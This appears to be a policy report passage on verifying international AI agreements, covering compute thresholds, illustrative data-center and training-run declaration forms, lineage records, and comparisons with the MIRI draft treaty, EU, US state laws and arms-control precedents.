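Any fixed trigger also becomes outdated. As chips get faster, more owners exceed it each year even if they do nothing unusual. A single rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips already counts as a covered cluster under the MIRI draft. Faster chips are a reason to raise the trigger, though more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Both texts leave room for changes. The Commerce Department expected to update its thresholds. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the cluster size immediately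 in an emergency, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the United States and China agree to keep it.

A threshold's unit can matter as much as its number. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the American rule did not specify the format. Its trigger could therefore be 101,000 H100s if counted in 16-bit operations, or about 50,500 in 8-bit. The MIRI draft avoids this by multiplying the operations by the number of bits, which gives 15,840 for an H100 in either format. Copying this method would help negotiators ensure that all states count the same way.

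### Which chips count together

A trigger for clusters also needs a rule for where a cluster ends. The American rule joined machines "transitively", so if machine A had a fast enough link to B, and B to C, all three belonged to the same cluster, even without a direct link between A and C.

Suppose a company has two buildings with 60,000 H100s each and a 200 Gbit/s link between them. Under the 100 Gbit/s limit in Biden's order, the buildings form one cluster of 120,000 chips, which the company must report. Under the 300 Gbit/s limit in the proposed rule, they are two clusters of 60,000, and the company does not have to report either one. A company could therefore avoid reporting by keeping the link's speed below the limit.

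The MIRI draft makes this harder by counting chips together if they meet any of three conditions: they are in the same place, the links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or their network lets them work on a job together. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because internet connections outside data centers are slower. The draft also forbids owners to split clusters to avoid the rule, or to move small sets of chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors.

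Neither text adds up all the chips one owner holds. A company with 16 H100s in each of 100 offices owns 1,600, but it has no covered cluster as long as the offices' chips aren't connected to each other. If it later connects them for a single job, they become a covered cluster, but an inspector would have to learn about the job to know that. Under Baker and colleagues' broader definition, which is based on who controls the chips, all 1,600 would be on the list from the start.

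"Control" also needs a definition. A parent company controls its subsidiaries, and a state may control companies that look private. A customer who rents 20,000 chips for a year decides what to run on them without owning them. Counting chips by owner would attribute those chips to the cloud company and miss the customer, who could be renting another 20,000 elsewhere. The safest approach is probably to calculate one total by owner and another by user, and let either trigger a declaration.

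### The form for Site A

The register in the MIRI draft lists the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Inspectors could start a count with this information, but they would also need a description of the building to judge whether the count is plausible and to find spaces that could hold unlisted chips.

The table below shows what a fuller declaration might look like for Site A, an imaginary data center with 50,000 H100s. A new site of this size would use faster chips, but the H100 keeps the arithmetic simple. The power figures assume that each eight-chip server draws 10.2 kW at full load, that network and storage equipment adds 10%, and that the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is 1.25. PUE is a data center's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment, so here cooling and electrical losses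 add another 25%.

- Servers: 6,250 × 10.2 kW ≈ 64 MW
- With network and storage: 64 MW × 1.10 ≈ 70 MW
- Whole site: 70 MW × 1.25 ≈ 88 MW

| Entry | What Site A's operator declares |
|---|---|
| Coordinates and site plan | Position of each building; fence line; plan of five halls, a substation and a cooling yard |
| Owner, operator, tenants | A property company owns the buildings; a cloud company owns the chips and runs the site; an AI developer rents halls 1 to 4; smaller customers share hall 5 |
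| Construction stage | All five halls complete and in use |
| Power | 100 MW grid connection; 30 backup diesel generators of 3 MW each; no other generation |
| Cooling | Equipment that can remove 95 MW of heat |
| Halls and racks | 625 racks in each hall, two servers in each rack |
| Chips | 50,000 H100s, with a list of serial numbers; peak of about 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit format |
| Internal network | Halls 1 to 4 form one cluster of 40,000 chips; hall 5 is a separate cluster of 10,000 |
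| Outside links | Two fiber routes with a combined 400 Gbit/s |
| Planned expansion | A sixth hall, identical to the others, within 12 months |

Site A has more than 3,000 times the computing capacity at which the MIRI draft requires a declaration. Its capacity would have been half the American threshold if the Commerce Department counted 16-bit operations, and about 1% below the threshold if it counted 8-bit operations.

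### What an inspector can do with each entry

Analysts use the coordinates to choose which satellite images to examine. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that commercial satellites can show details smaller than a meter, enough to identify specialized cooling units and the movement of computing equipment. The site plan adds a statement of what each building is for. If an image shows a sixth building inside the fence before Site A's operator has reported any construction, analysts have reason to ask the operator about it. The plan also settles which doors inspectors may ask to have opened, to avoid disputes when they arrive.

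Site A has an owner, an operator and several tenants, and an inspector needs something different from each. The owner of the buildings can supply construction drawings. The cloud company has purchase records for the chips, which inspectors can compare with the distributor's sales records. The AI developer in halls 1 to 4 knows what is being computed there. The tenants of hall 5 are harder to declare because they are small customers who may change every week. The operator could perhaps list only those who rent more chips than the agreement's trigger and report the rest as a total. Declaring names also makes it possible to add up what a company controls at different sites.

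The construction stage matters mostly for timing, because inspectors learn most about a hall while it is empty, when they can trace the cables and pipes before racks block the view. For a site still under construction, this entry would include the expected dates for the roof, the grid connection and the first chips. Satellite images can check at least the roof date.

The entries on power and cooling show the most hardware the site could run. At Site A, each H100 accounts for about 1.75 kW of the 88 MW total, including its share of the power used by everything else on the site. The grid connection allows 100 MW, so the spare 12 MW could supply nearly 7,000 more H100s. The spare capacity may just be an operating margin, but an inspector would want to know where those chips could go. The backup generators need their own entry because they could supply another 90 MW without using the grid connection.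 A company normally runs them only during tests and power cuts, and fuel deliveries would reveal it if they ran all month.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, so the cooling equipment sets a second, independent limit on how much power the facility can use. At Site A, that limit is 95 MW. If the operator had declared 88 MW of power but 200 MW of cooling, it would need to explain one of the two figures. Wasil and colleagues think infrared images are a promising way to detect the heat even when the owner has concealed the building, although the owner could pump heat into a large body of water.

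Breaking down a facility's chip count by hall and rack gives people smaller numbers they can check. For example, 50,000 chips could be declared as five halls of 625 racks each, with two servers per rack and eight chips per server. In an afternoon, an inspector can count the racks in one hall and open a few of them.

The chip entry needs the type as well as the count, because 50,000 chips that are twice as fast as the H100 make a cluster twice as powerful as 50,000 H100s. Serial numbers let inspectors compare the list with the manufacturer's records and notice if the owner counts one chip at two sites or moves a batch before a visit. Krawec's hardware inventory would collect much the same information. Declared totals also make customs records more useful. Wasil and his co-authors suggest looking for imports of advanced chips far beyond what a region's declared facilities need, which requires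 knowing how many chips those facilities have.

Inspectors use the network entry to judge how large a single job could be. Site A's operator declares clusters of 40,000 and 10,000 chips. Enough cable and switches between hall 5 and the others would turn these into one cluster of 50,000, without any change to the building, the chips or the power supply. Outside links matter too, because a fast line to another data center could let the two share a training run. The network entries are probably the easiest on the form to falsify after an inspection and the hardest to check from outside.

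Plans for expansion can explain things that would otherwise look suspicious, such as an empty hall or an oversized pipe. They also have to be consistent with the other entries. A sixth hall would bring Site A to about 105 MW, which is more than its grid connection allows. Either the operator plans a bigger connection or more generators that it hasn't declared, or it doesn't intend to run all six halls at full load. Cross-checks like this are the main reason to ask for so many entries, because inventing ten numbers that agree with each other, with the utility's records and with a satellite image is much harder than lying about one.

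### Article V of the MIRI draft

Under Article V of the MIRI draft, each state has 120 days from the agreement taking effect to find all its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit the register. After that, it must update the register at least every 90 days. A state that wants to move AI chips, at home or abroad, must give at least 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's equivalent of the IAEA. The body's inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, the state can move the chips first and report as soon as practicable.

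The 14-day notice rule covers changes between updates that the register cannot show. Suppose Site A's operator installed 10,000 undeclared H100s the day after one update and removed them just before the next. The two registers would be identical, but the extra chips could have performed about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the meantime, thirty times the largest run the draft allows. Under the notice rule, moving the chips without notice is itself a breach, which a single photograph of a truck could expose.

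Article V also restricts where AI chips can be kept. States should avoid mixing them with other computers in the same facility, and must not spread them across too many places to monitor. Inspectors must be able to reach every site, and the draft suggests being within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights as a possible standard. Large data centers would stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger facility and use it remotely, which Scher and colleagues consider a modest demand because cloud customers already use chips this way.

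Broken chips count as working until the technical body has certified their destruction, so that nobody can report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere. This could become tedious at a large site. If 5% of Site A's chips failed each year, the operator would have to account for about 2,500 of them, or nearly 50 a week, and would have to give two weeks' notice and get approval before sending any away. Monthly batches and a declared stock of spares would probably make this manageable.

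The 120 days look optimistic to an outsider. Scher and his co-authors think that authorities could locate the large data centers in days or weeks, but they concede that moving the small clusters could take longer if there is nowhere to put them yet. The first registers would contain many honest mistakes, and an agreement would need a way to correct them without treating each one as cheating.

### Coordinates and site diagrams under START I

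States have accepted duties of this kind before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the parties listed their capital ships by tonnage and notified each other when they replaced one. START I, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, is the closer parallel. According to Scher and colleagues, it came with a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams showing where each side's declared strategic arms were. Inspectors then made hundreds of visits under the treaty in the first few years.

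Each side was, in effect, handing a list of targets to the country most likely to attack it. Both seem to have tolerated this partly because each had watched the other's missile sites from space for decades and would have learned little from the coordinates alone. The same is probably true of the largest AI data centers, many of which companies advertise. Scher and his co-authors expect intelligence agencies to know already where the big ones are. States will hesitate longer to declare small sites, because the declaration may be the only way a rival learns where they are.

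START I also shows that a declaration need not be public to be useful. The other party needs the coordinates to carry out its checks, but they can be withheld from the public, including terrorists. Keeping them confidential would be harder in an AI agreement with many members than in a treaty between two. The MIRI draft addresses this by sending the register to the technical body, while the United States and China each continue to verify independently.

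### What operators already report

Operators already report much of the information the form requires. The EU has the most systematic rules. Under a 2024 regulation that supplements its Energy Efficiency Directive, data centers whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kW must report every year to a European database. Their reports include the owner, operator, location, floor area, installed power, and energy and water use, among other things. At Site A's 1.4 kW of computing equipment per chip, 500 kW corresponds to about 360 H100s, so the EU rule covers much smaller sites than the American security rule would have. However, it exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, which are the ones a rival would worry about most.

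The United States has no comparable national register. Developers there make local filings instead: a zoning application to the county or city, a connection request to the utility, and usually an air-quality permit application that lists the backup generators. A 2025 Texas law requires customers that want 75 MW or more from the grid to tell the utility about their backup generators and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. The law would cover a site the size of Site A.

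In China, a company needs a telecommunications license to sell data-center services, and large construction projects go through a government review of their energy use before work starts. The authorities therefore learn the location and expected power demand of a big site early.

These rules do not require operators to report how many AI chips a building holds, what their serial numbers are or how they are connected, and energy and planning officials have little reason to ask. The information operators do report stays with their own government or, in the EU's case, with the EU. An agreement would have to add the hardware entries and give a foreign party access to the declarations.

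The existing filings would still be useful for checking declarations. A company that wants 100 MW has to tell its utility, whatever it writes in a treaty declaration, and inspectors could ask for both documents. The utility filing has the advantage that the utility would notice if it were wrong.

### When to declare, and when to declare again

An operator could file its first declaration when it decides to build, when it breaks ground or when the chips arrive. The IAEA's modified Code 3.1 starts from the decision to build. Data centers take far less time to build than a reprocessing plant, which in one respect weakens the case for an early date. But it also strengthens the case, because if construction takes a year or less, a state that hears about a site only at the end has almost no time to object.

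Nobody outside a company can see its decision to use a site. Companies look at many sites, drop most of them, and keep quiet about the rest so that land prices don't rise. Ground-breaking is visible from space, so rivals can check whether a state reported it on time, but using it as the trigger for a declaration would miss conversions of existing buildings. xAI put its Colossus cluster in a disused factory in Memphis in 2024 and said the job took 122 days. A site becomes able to do something dangerous when the chips are delivered, which is also the latest point at which a declaration is still useful.

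Each text solves part of this problem. The American rule would have required companies to report their plans six months ahead, which would have covered even Colossus, though a company could always claim that it had decided late. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a declared facility, so a site cannot lawfully obtain chips unless it is on the register. This protects the agreement against a late declaration but does little to help inspectors prepare.

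A sensible agreement would probably set several deadlines for declaring information. The operator could send a short notice when it signs a contract for land or applies for a grid connection, since both create records that an inspector can ask to see. It would submit the site plan and the entries on power and cooling before construction or conversion starts, and the entries on halls, racks and network before the first chips arrive. It would add serial numbers as it installs the chips. If it abandoned the project, it would report this, and inspectors could visit the site to confirm it.

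After that, the question is which changes can wait for the next 90-day update. Replacing a failed server with an identical one from the declared spares can wait, and so can a new small customer in hall 5. Advance notice makes sense for anything that raises what the site can do or makes it harder to check:

- new chips, or a different type of chip in the old racks
- a link that joins two clusters, or a faster line to another data center
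- more grid power, generators or cooling
- a new building, or a new use for an old one
- a new operator or a new main tenant

The agreement would also have to limit small increases in capacity. If an operator may add 2% without notice, it can do so every month and end the year with 27% more. A cap on the total added since the last inspection would prevent that. The link between clusters is the hardest item on the list to enforce, because technicians can install it over a weekend and remove it before the next visit.

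## Declaring a planned training run

Inspectors would need a declaration of each large training run before it starts so that they have time to object. A facility declaration would not show whether the AI developer in Site A's halls 1 to 4 plans to answer customers' questions or to train the most capable model in the world.

Advance notice can be useful even if nobody limits training. An article in the online magazine War on the Rocks considers a possible agreement in which the United States and China would each declare any run above a set amount of computing and let a joint body monitor it. The article describes this as a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, since both countries could keep developing AI, but it could make surprises less damaging. The bargain depends on neither side expecting a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, because a state that expected this would have little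 reason to warn its rival.

### Yearly plans under the Chemical Weapons Convention

States have declared industrial plans to an international body since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Many chemicals have both civilian and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and dyes but can also be made into mustard gas. A state must declare to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons any site that made, processed or consumed more than a tonne of it in any of the past three years, or that expects to do so next year.

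The Convention's Verification Annex sets three deadlines for this group of chemicals:

- At least 60 days before each calendar year, the state declares how much each site expects to make, process or consume, at what times and for what purposes.
- At least five days before any additional activity begins, the state declares that too.
- Within 90 days after the year ends, it declares what its sites actually did.

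For the most dangerous group of chemicals, which includes nerve agents such as sarin, states must submit their plans 90 days before the year starts and give 180 days' notice of changes to a declared facility.

The five-day rule covers only additions to the plan. A site that makes less than it expected can report the shortfall in its next report on past activities. The same rule would suit AI training, because a run might cause concern if it grows but not if it ends early. But a yearly plan works better for a chemical plant, which may make the same product for decades, than for an AI company that revises its plans within weeks. Under an AI agreement, companies could submit a yearly outline of large runs and a detailed declaration some weeks before each one, since five days would hardly be enough for inspectors to read the training code.

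### The form for a run at Site A

The illustrative form below combines what the MIRI draft requires with the entries an inspector would need to check the amount of computing. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one.

| Entry | What the developer declares |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A general-purpose language model for sale to businesses and the public |
| Developer | The company that rents halls 1 to 4, and the manager responsible for the run |
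| Site and chips | All five halls of Site A, 50,000 H100s, once the operator has connected hall 5 to the others |
| Dates | March 1 to about April 28, 2027, for pre-training |
| Model | A new language model with 500 billion parameters, all active for every token |
| Data and starting point | 33.3 trillion tokens; no earlier model |
| Number format | 16-bit |
| Compute budget | 10^26 FLOP for pre-training; up to 10^25 more for reinforcement learning |
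| Code | The complete training code, which inspectors can read on site |
| Permitted changes | Learning rate, order of the data, replacement of failed chips |
| Conditions for stopping | An exhausted budget, theft of the weights, or a score above an agreed mark on a test of dangerous skills |
| Conditions for declaring again | More than 5% over budget, more parameters, new data, another number format or another site |

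As on the nuclear questionnaire, the purpose is the easiest entry to falsify. The declaration lists permitted changes because engineers constantly adjust a run, for example by lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. If they had to pause the run for approval each time, Site A would lose about $3 million for each day of waiting, assuming a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour.

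The 5% margin is for accidents. When chips fail, the developer has to repeat the steps since the last checkpoint, which uses more computing than planned. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar allowance under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits. The treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Neither side could predict the size of an explosion exactly, so they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

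### Two estimates of the same run

An inspector can estimate a run's computing from the model or from the chips, and the two results should agree.

The estimate from the model is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For the run on the form, this gives

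6 × 500 billion × 33.3 trillion ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

The estimate from the chips is chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × time. An H100's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s (the MIRI draft rounds this to 990), so in one day at 40% utilization Site A performs

50,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 58 days, which matches the dates on the form. With only the 40,000 chips in halls 1 to 4, the run would take about 73 days. A developer that declared only those halls and a 58-day run would have to explain where the rest of the computing would come from.

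Suppose instead that the developer declared 80 days on all 50,000 chips. At 40% utilization, that is enough for about 1.37 × 10^26 FLOP, or 37% more than the model needs. The developer might expect a utilization of only 29%, or it might be planning a second job. Inspectors could time a few training steps to find out which utilization is realistic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a broader version of this check, called compute accounting. A data center records what its chips do, and a verifier confirms the records, perhaps by re-running some of the work. The data center then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

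The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives enough detail to test both estimates on a real run. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them are active for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the first estimate gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pre-training took about 2.66 million GPU-hours on H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same peak speed. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the two estimates agree if utilization was about 35%, which is plausible. If DeepSeek had declared only the total number of parameters, the first estimate would have been 18 times too high, so a form has to ask for the number of active parameters.

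The first estimate is approximate. It leaves out part of the computing used to relate tokens to each other, which grows as the model processes longer texts. It also suits pre-training much better than reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software reinforces the successful attempts. Generating attempts also takes computing, even when the developer discards them. Inspectors would have to rely mostly on the estimate from the chips for reinforcement learning.

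### Why the number format matters

V3's training used 8-bit numbers for much of the work. The run used only about 17% of the chips' 8-bit peak, which is about double their 16-bit peak. An inspector who didn't know the number format couldn't tell whether the chips had been half idle.

The number format also affects how much training a small cluster can do before the run has to be declared. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, the same chips need about 18 days, mostly because of the change in format.

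The MIRI draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so 10^22 operations in 8-bit format count as 10^22. This stops a developer from shrinking its total by arguing that an 8-bit operation is half as much work and should count as half.

### Article IV of the MIRI draft

Article IV of the MIRI draft sets two main thresholds. Developers may train freely up to 10^22 FLOP, and nobody may train above 10^24. Between the two, each run has to go through the following procedure:

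1. Before the run starts, the state reports it to the Coalition Technical Body. The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP.
2. The body's staff examine the code and data under supervision, either at the training facility or through a secure system. If they don't get enough access, the body can refuse the run.
3. The body approves a set of small changes in advance. The developer must report any it makes.
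4. Inspectors from the United States and China, who must be physically at the facility, check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Both must give written approval, and either can refuse or demand changes.
5. The body may monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, including the finished model. If it finds worrying capabilities or behavior, it can pause the run or a whole class of runs.

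Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from the facility. If a state discovers an undeclared run that needed approval, it must report the run and halt it. The run may resume only if the body approves.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which under the draft includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so an agreement could not stop people from using them, but it could stop people from making large changes to them.

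Reporting before the start is essential at these thresholds because Site A would pass 10^22 FLOP in about eight minutes and 10^24 in 14 hours. The run on the form is a hundred times the upper limit, so the draft would ban it. Scher and his co-authors set that limit slightly below the computing used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave room for better algorithms.

The lower threshold looks expensive to enforce. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 2,800 chip-hours, or about $7,000 at the same rental price, and AI companies run many experiments of that size. Two governments would have to send inspectors to approve each one. The draft lets the technical body make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, either by presuming approval or by allowing runs above the upper limit under its oversight. These exceptions would reduce the burden for specialized models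 but not for ordinary research on language models, which the draft is meant to slow down anyway.

Article IV requires notice before a training run starts but doesn't say how many days before, while Article V specifies 14 days for moving chips. Article IV also sets no deadline for the inspectors' decision, and they don't have to give reasons for a refusal. Either country could therefore block the other's runs for commercial advantage, although it would have to expect the same in return.

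### What the law requires in late 2026

The laws closest to Article IV are in the EU and three American states. All use training compute to define which developers they cover, and none requires approval of a run.

The EU threshold for a general-purpose model that can generate language is 10^23 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Developers of such models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain that the AI Act presumes systemic risk in models above 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that the model will meet it, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. A recital in the Act notes that developers allocate computing in advance, so they can know before training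 ends that a model will meet the threshold.

The notice may still come after training starts. If Site A's developer counted its two weeks from the first day of training, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP on the sixth day and reach about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP by the deadline.

California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP. AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to use that much, but the main report on the model, a public transparency report, isn't due until the developer releases it. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include a summary of their risk assessments in that report. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally. The transparency report doesn't have to mention chips, sites or training dates.

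New York and Illinois use the same threshold, but their laws take effect only on January 1, 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a covered model in the state. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not details of a planned run. Illinois has a similar requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and will also require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

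| Law | Threshold | Closest duty to declaring a run | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission of the model | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will |
| California | 10^26 | Publish a report on the model | By the time of release |
| New York, from 2027 | 10^26 | File the company's details | Before development; renew every two years |
| Illinois, from 2027 | 10^26 | File the company's details | Before development; renew every year |

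US lawmakers and regulators have considered duties that would apply before training. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before they started training, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The US Commerce Department's stalled 2024 rule would have covered plans for training runs as well as clusters. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to send the department confidential reports. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes these reports as covering the risks of using models inside the company, which arise only after the models have been trained.

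### Where one run ends

A developer usually makes a model in several steps. It may pre-train a model, improve it with reinforcement learning, use it to write training data for a second model, and then train a smaller model to imitate the second (distillation). If each step counts as a separate run, a large project can look like several small ones.

The MIRI draft defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings. But Article IV sets its limits for each run and has no rule for adding runs together. Five rounds of post-training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each stay under the limit of 10^23, although together they come to 4.5 × 10^23. The three American state laws, however, add the compute for the original training to that for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other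 material changes the developer makes. The run on the form comes to 9.99 × 10^25 FLOP before rounding, so in California pre-training alone would leave it just below the threshold, and almost any reinforcement learning would take it over.

Synthetic data is a bigger gap in the MIRI draft. A developer could train a model with 50 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens using 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just within the upper limit, and have an older model with 500 billion parameters generate all the training text. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter per token, but that still comes to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. The draft's definition leaves this out because generating text doesn't change any parameters. A recital in the EU's AI Act, by contrast, counts synthetic-data generation toward the total, along with pre-training and fine-tuning.

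Published figures suggest that the later stages of training became more important during 2025. DeepSeek reported that the reasoning training for its R1 model took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of what it had used for V3, the model R1 was built on. For V3.2, released in December 2025, it reported that post-training cost more than 10% as much as pre-training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning took about as much computing as pre-training. The companies reported these figures themselves, and the shares evidently vary widely.

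Much of a company's computing may not go into any released model. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of released models took a minority of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development. A rule that covered only final runs would therefore miss most of the work. Public information about 2026 is harder to find. Fist and colleagues note that outsiders poorly understand how much AI companies gain from better data, more reinforcement learning or larger models, and that the law mostly doesn't require companies to disclose this information.

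Several companies could also split a run. If four companies trained the same model in turn, using 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP each, the total would reach 10^26 FLOP, but no company would exceed California's threshold alone. *War on the Rocks* treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding hidden clusters. Scher and Thiergart warn that a large run could be spread across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so monitoring under an agreement may have to include fairly small data centers.

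The budget should probably cover a finished model rather than a single run. The developer would declare all the computing that changed the model's parameters or produced data for it, whoever did the work, listing each stage separately. This only works if inspectors can trace the model back to its parent models and datasets. It also needs a cutoff, because otherwise each new model's total would include the computing used for every model whose text it had learned from.

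### The dispute over compute thresholds

The main objection to compute thresholds is that better algorithms quickly make them outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now could match one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. A single invention can also have a similar effect at once. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better algorithms as well as training. Otherwise the threshold would have to keep falling, and they think ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

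Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, a small training run can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small model through distillation. Developers can also get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, and training thresholds don't count that computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could weaken their agreement, and Scher and Thiergart say that future agreements may have to cover post-training or inference.

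In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the thresholds as a first filter, arguing that training compute shows which models deserve a closer look but shouldn't alone determine what developers must do about the risks. This defense works better for a threshold that triggers a declaration than for one that triggers a ban, because a developer whose harmless run exceeds the threshold only has to fill in a form rather than give up the model. Neither kind catches a dangerous run that stays below the threshold. The EU partly covers this case by letting the Commission designate models as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

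Critics often prefer a threshold based on what a model can do. Scher and colleagues do too, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. This is close to decisive for a declaration of plans, because the developer files it before there is a model to test. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions, first by January 1, 2027 and then every year. By law, it must also consider whether developers can know before training that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

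## Declaring and checking datasets and model lineage

To judge a training run, inspectors need to know what goes into it as well as how much compute it uses. A run that uses little compute can still produce a powerful model if it starts from an existing powerful model or trains on that model's outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) notes that adapting an existing model usually takes orders of magnitude less compute than training one from scratch.

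In January 2025, DeepSeek reported fine-tuning smaller models from other developers on about 800,000 answers, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with its own reinforcement learning instead solved 47%. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The MIRI draft lets anyone use more than six times that amount without giving notice.

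### The dataset record

The MIRI draft would make developers of larger runs submit all their training data. Inspectors could not read it, though. The run planned at Site A uses 33.3 trillion tokens, and a person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 190,000 years. Inspectors therefore need a record that helps them decide where to look. For Site A it might contain the following:

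| Entry | What the developer declares |
|---|---|
| Sources | Web pages, 22 trillion tokens; computer code, 5 trillion; licensed books and papers, 3 trillion; synthetic text, 3.3 trillion |
| Size | About 130 terabytes in 100,000 files |
| Filtering | The programs that removed duplicates, spam and instructions for making weapons, and how much each removed |
| Synthetic share | 10%, all from Tutor, the developer's earlier model with 100 billion parameters |
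| Sensitive domains | 40 billion tokens of virology papers; 300 billion tokens of security software; no classified material |

Inspectors can test the filtering entry by running the same programs on a sample of the raw data. The sensitive domains need their own entry because they are easy to overlook in the totals. The virology papers, for example, make up about 0.1% of the dataset.

The synthetic entry shows that the form for the run is incomplete. The form lists no earlier model, which is correct for the weights, but Tutor generated a tenth of the text. Inspectors could check this by running Tutor on the same prompts again. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a model's output can be reproduced bit for bit on Nvidia chips. The developer has to record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions and how it split the model across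 chips, and avoid one class of operations whose order varies. It would also have to keep the prompts and random seeds.

### The lineage record

A lineage record lists every model that contributed to the finished one. For each, the developer declares the parent models, the checkpoint it started from, what it did to them, the data it used and the final weights. Suppose Site A's developer eventually sells a model called Small, with this history:

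- **Base** starts from random weights, and the developer pre-trains it on the dataset above.
- **Chat** is the last checkpoint of Base after reinforcement learning.
- **Code** is an earlier checkpoint of Base that another company fine-tuned on software.
- **Merged** is the average of the weights of Chat and Code.
- **Small** has 20 billion parameters and starts from new random weights. The developer trains it on 2 trillion tokens of text from Merged.

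In short: random weights → Base → Chat and Code → Merged → text → Small.

An inspector would ask about Base's random starting point, since an undeclared parent there would affect every later model. Tutor needs its own lineage record for the same reason. Another company holds Code's data, so Site A's developer may not be able to answer questions about it.

Merged would be easy to miss because averaging two sets of weights takes almost no computing, so it leaves no visible gap in the record of what the chips did. Small would be even harder to detect, because training it takes only 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP and its weights don't descend from Merged's. If the developer described Small's 2 trillion training tokens as web text, the record would show a small model that wasn't derived from any other.

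### What the EU asks for

The EU already makes developers disclose some of this. In July 2025 the European Commission published a template for the public summary of training content that the AI Act requires. A voluntary code of practice, published the same month, includes a model documentation form that developers can use to meet the Act's separate duty to keep technical documentation.

| | Public summary | Model documentation form |
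|---|---|---|
| Readers | Everyone | The EU's AI Office on request; companies that build on the model get part of it |
| Amount of text | One of three bands, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens | The number of data points |
| Sources | Large public datasets by name; the top 10% of scraped websites by amount of content | The types of source, and how the developer obtained and selected the data |
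| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | The methods and models that generated it |
| Earlier models | The model that the developer modified | The models that this one depends on |

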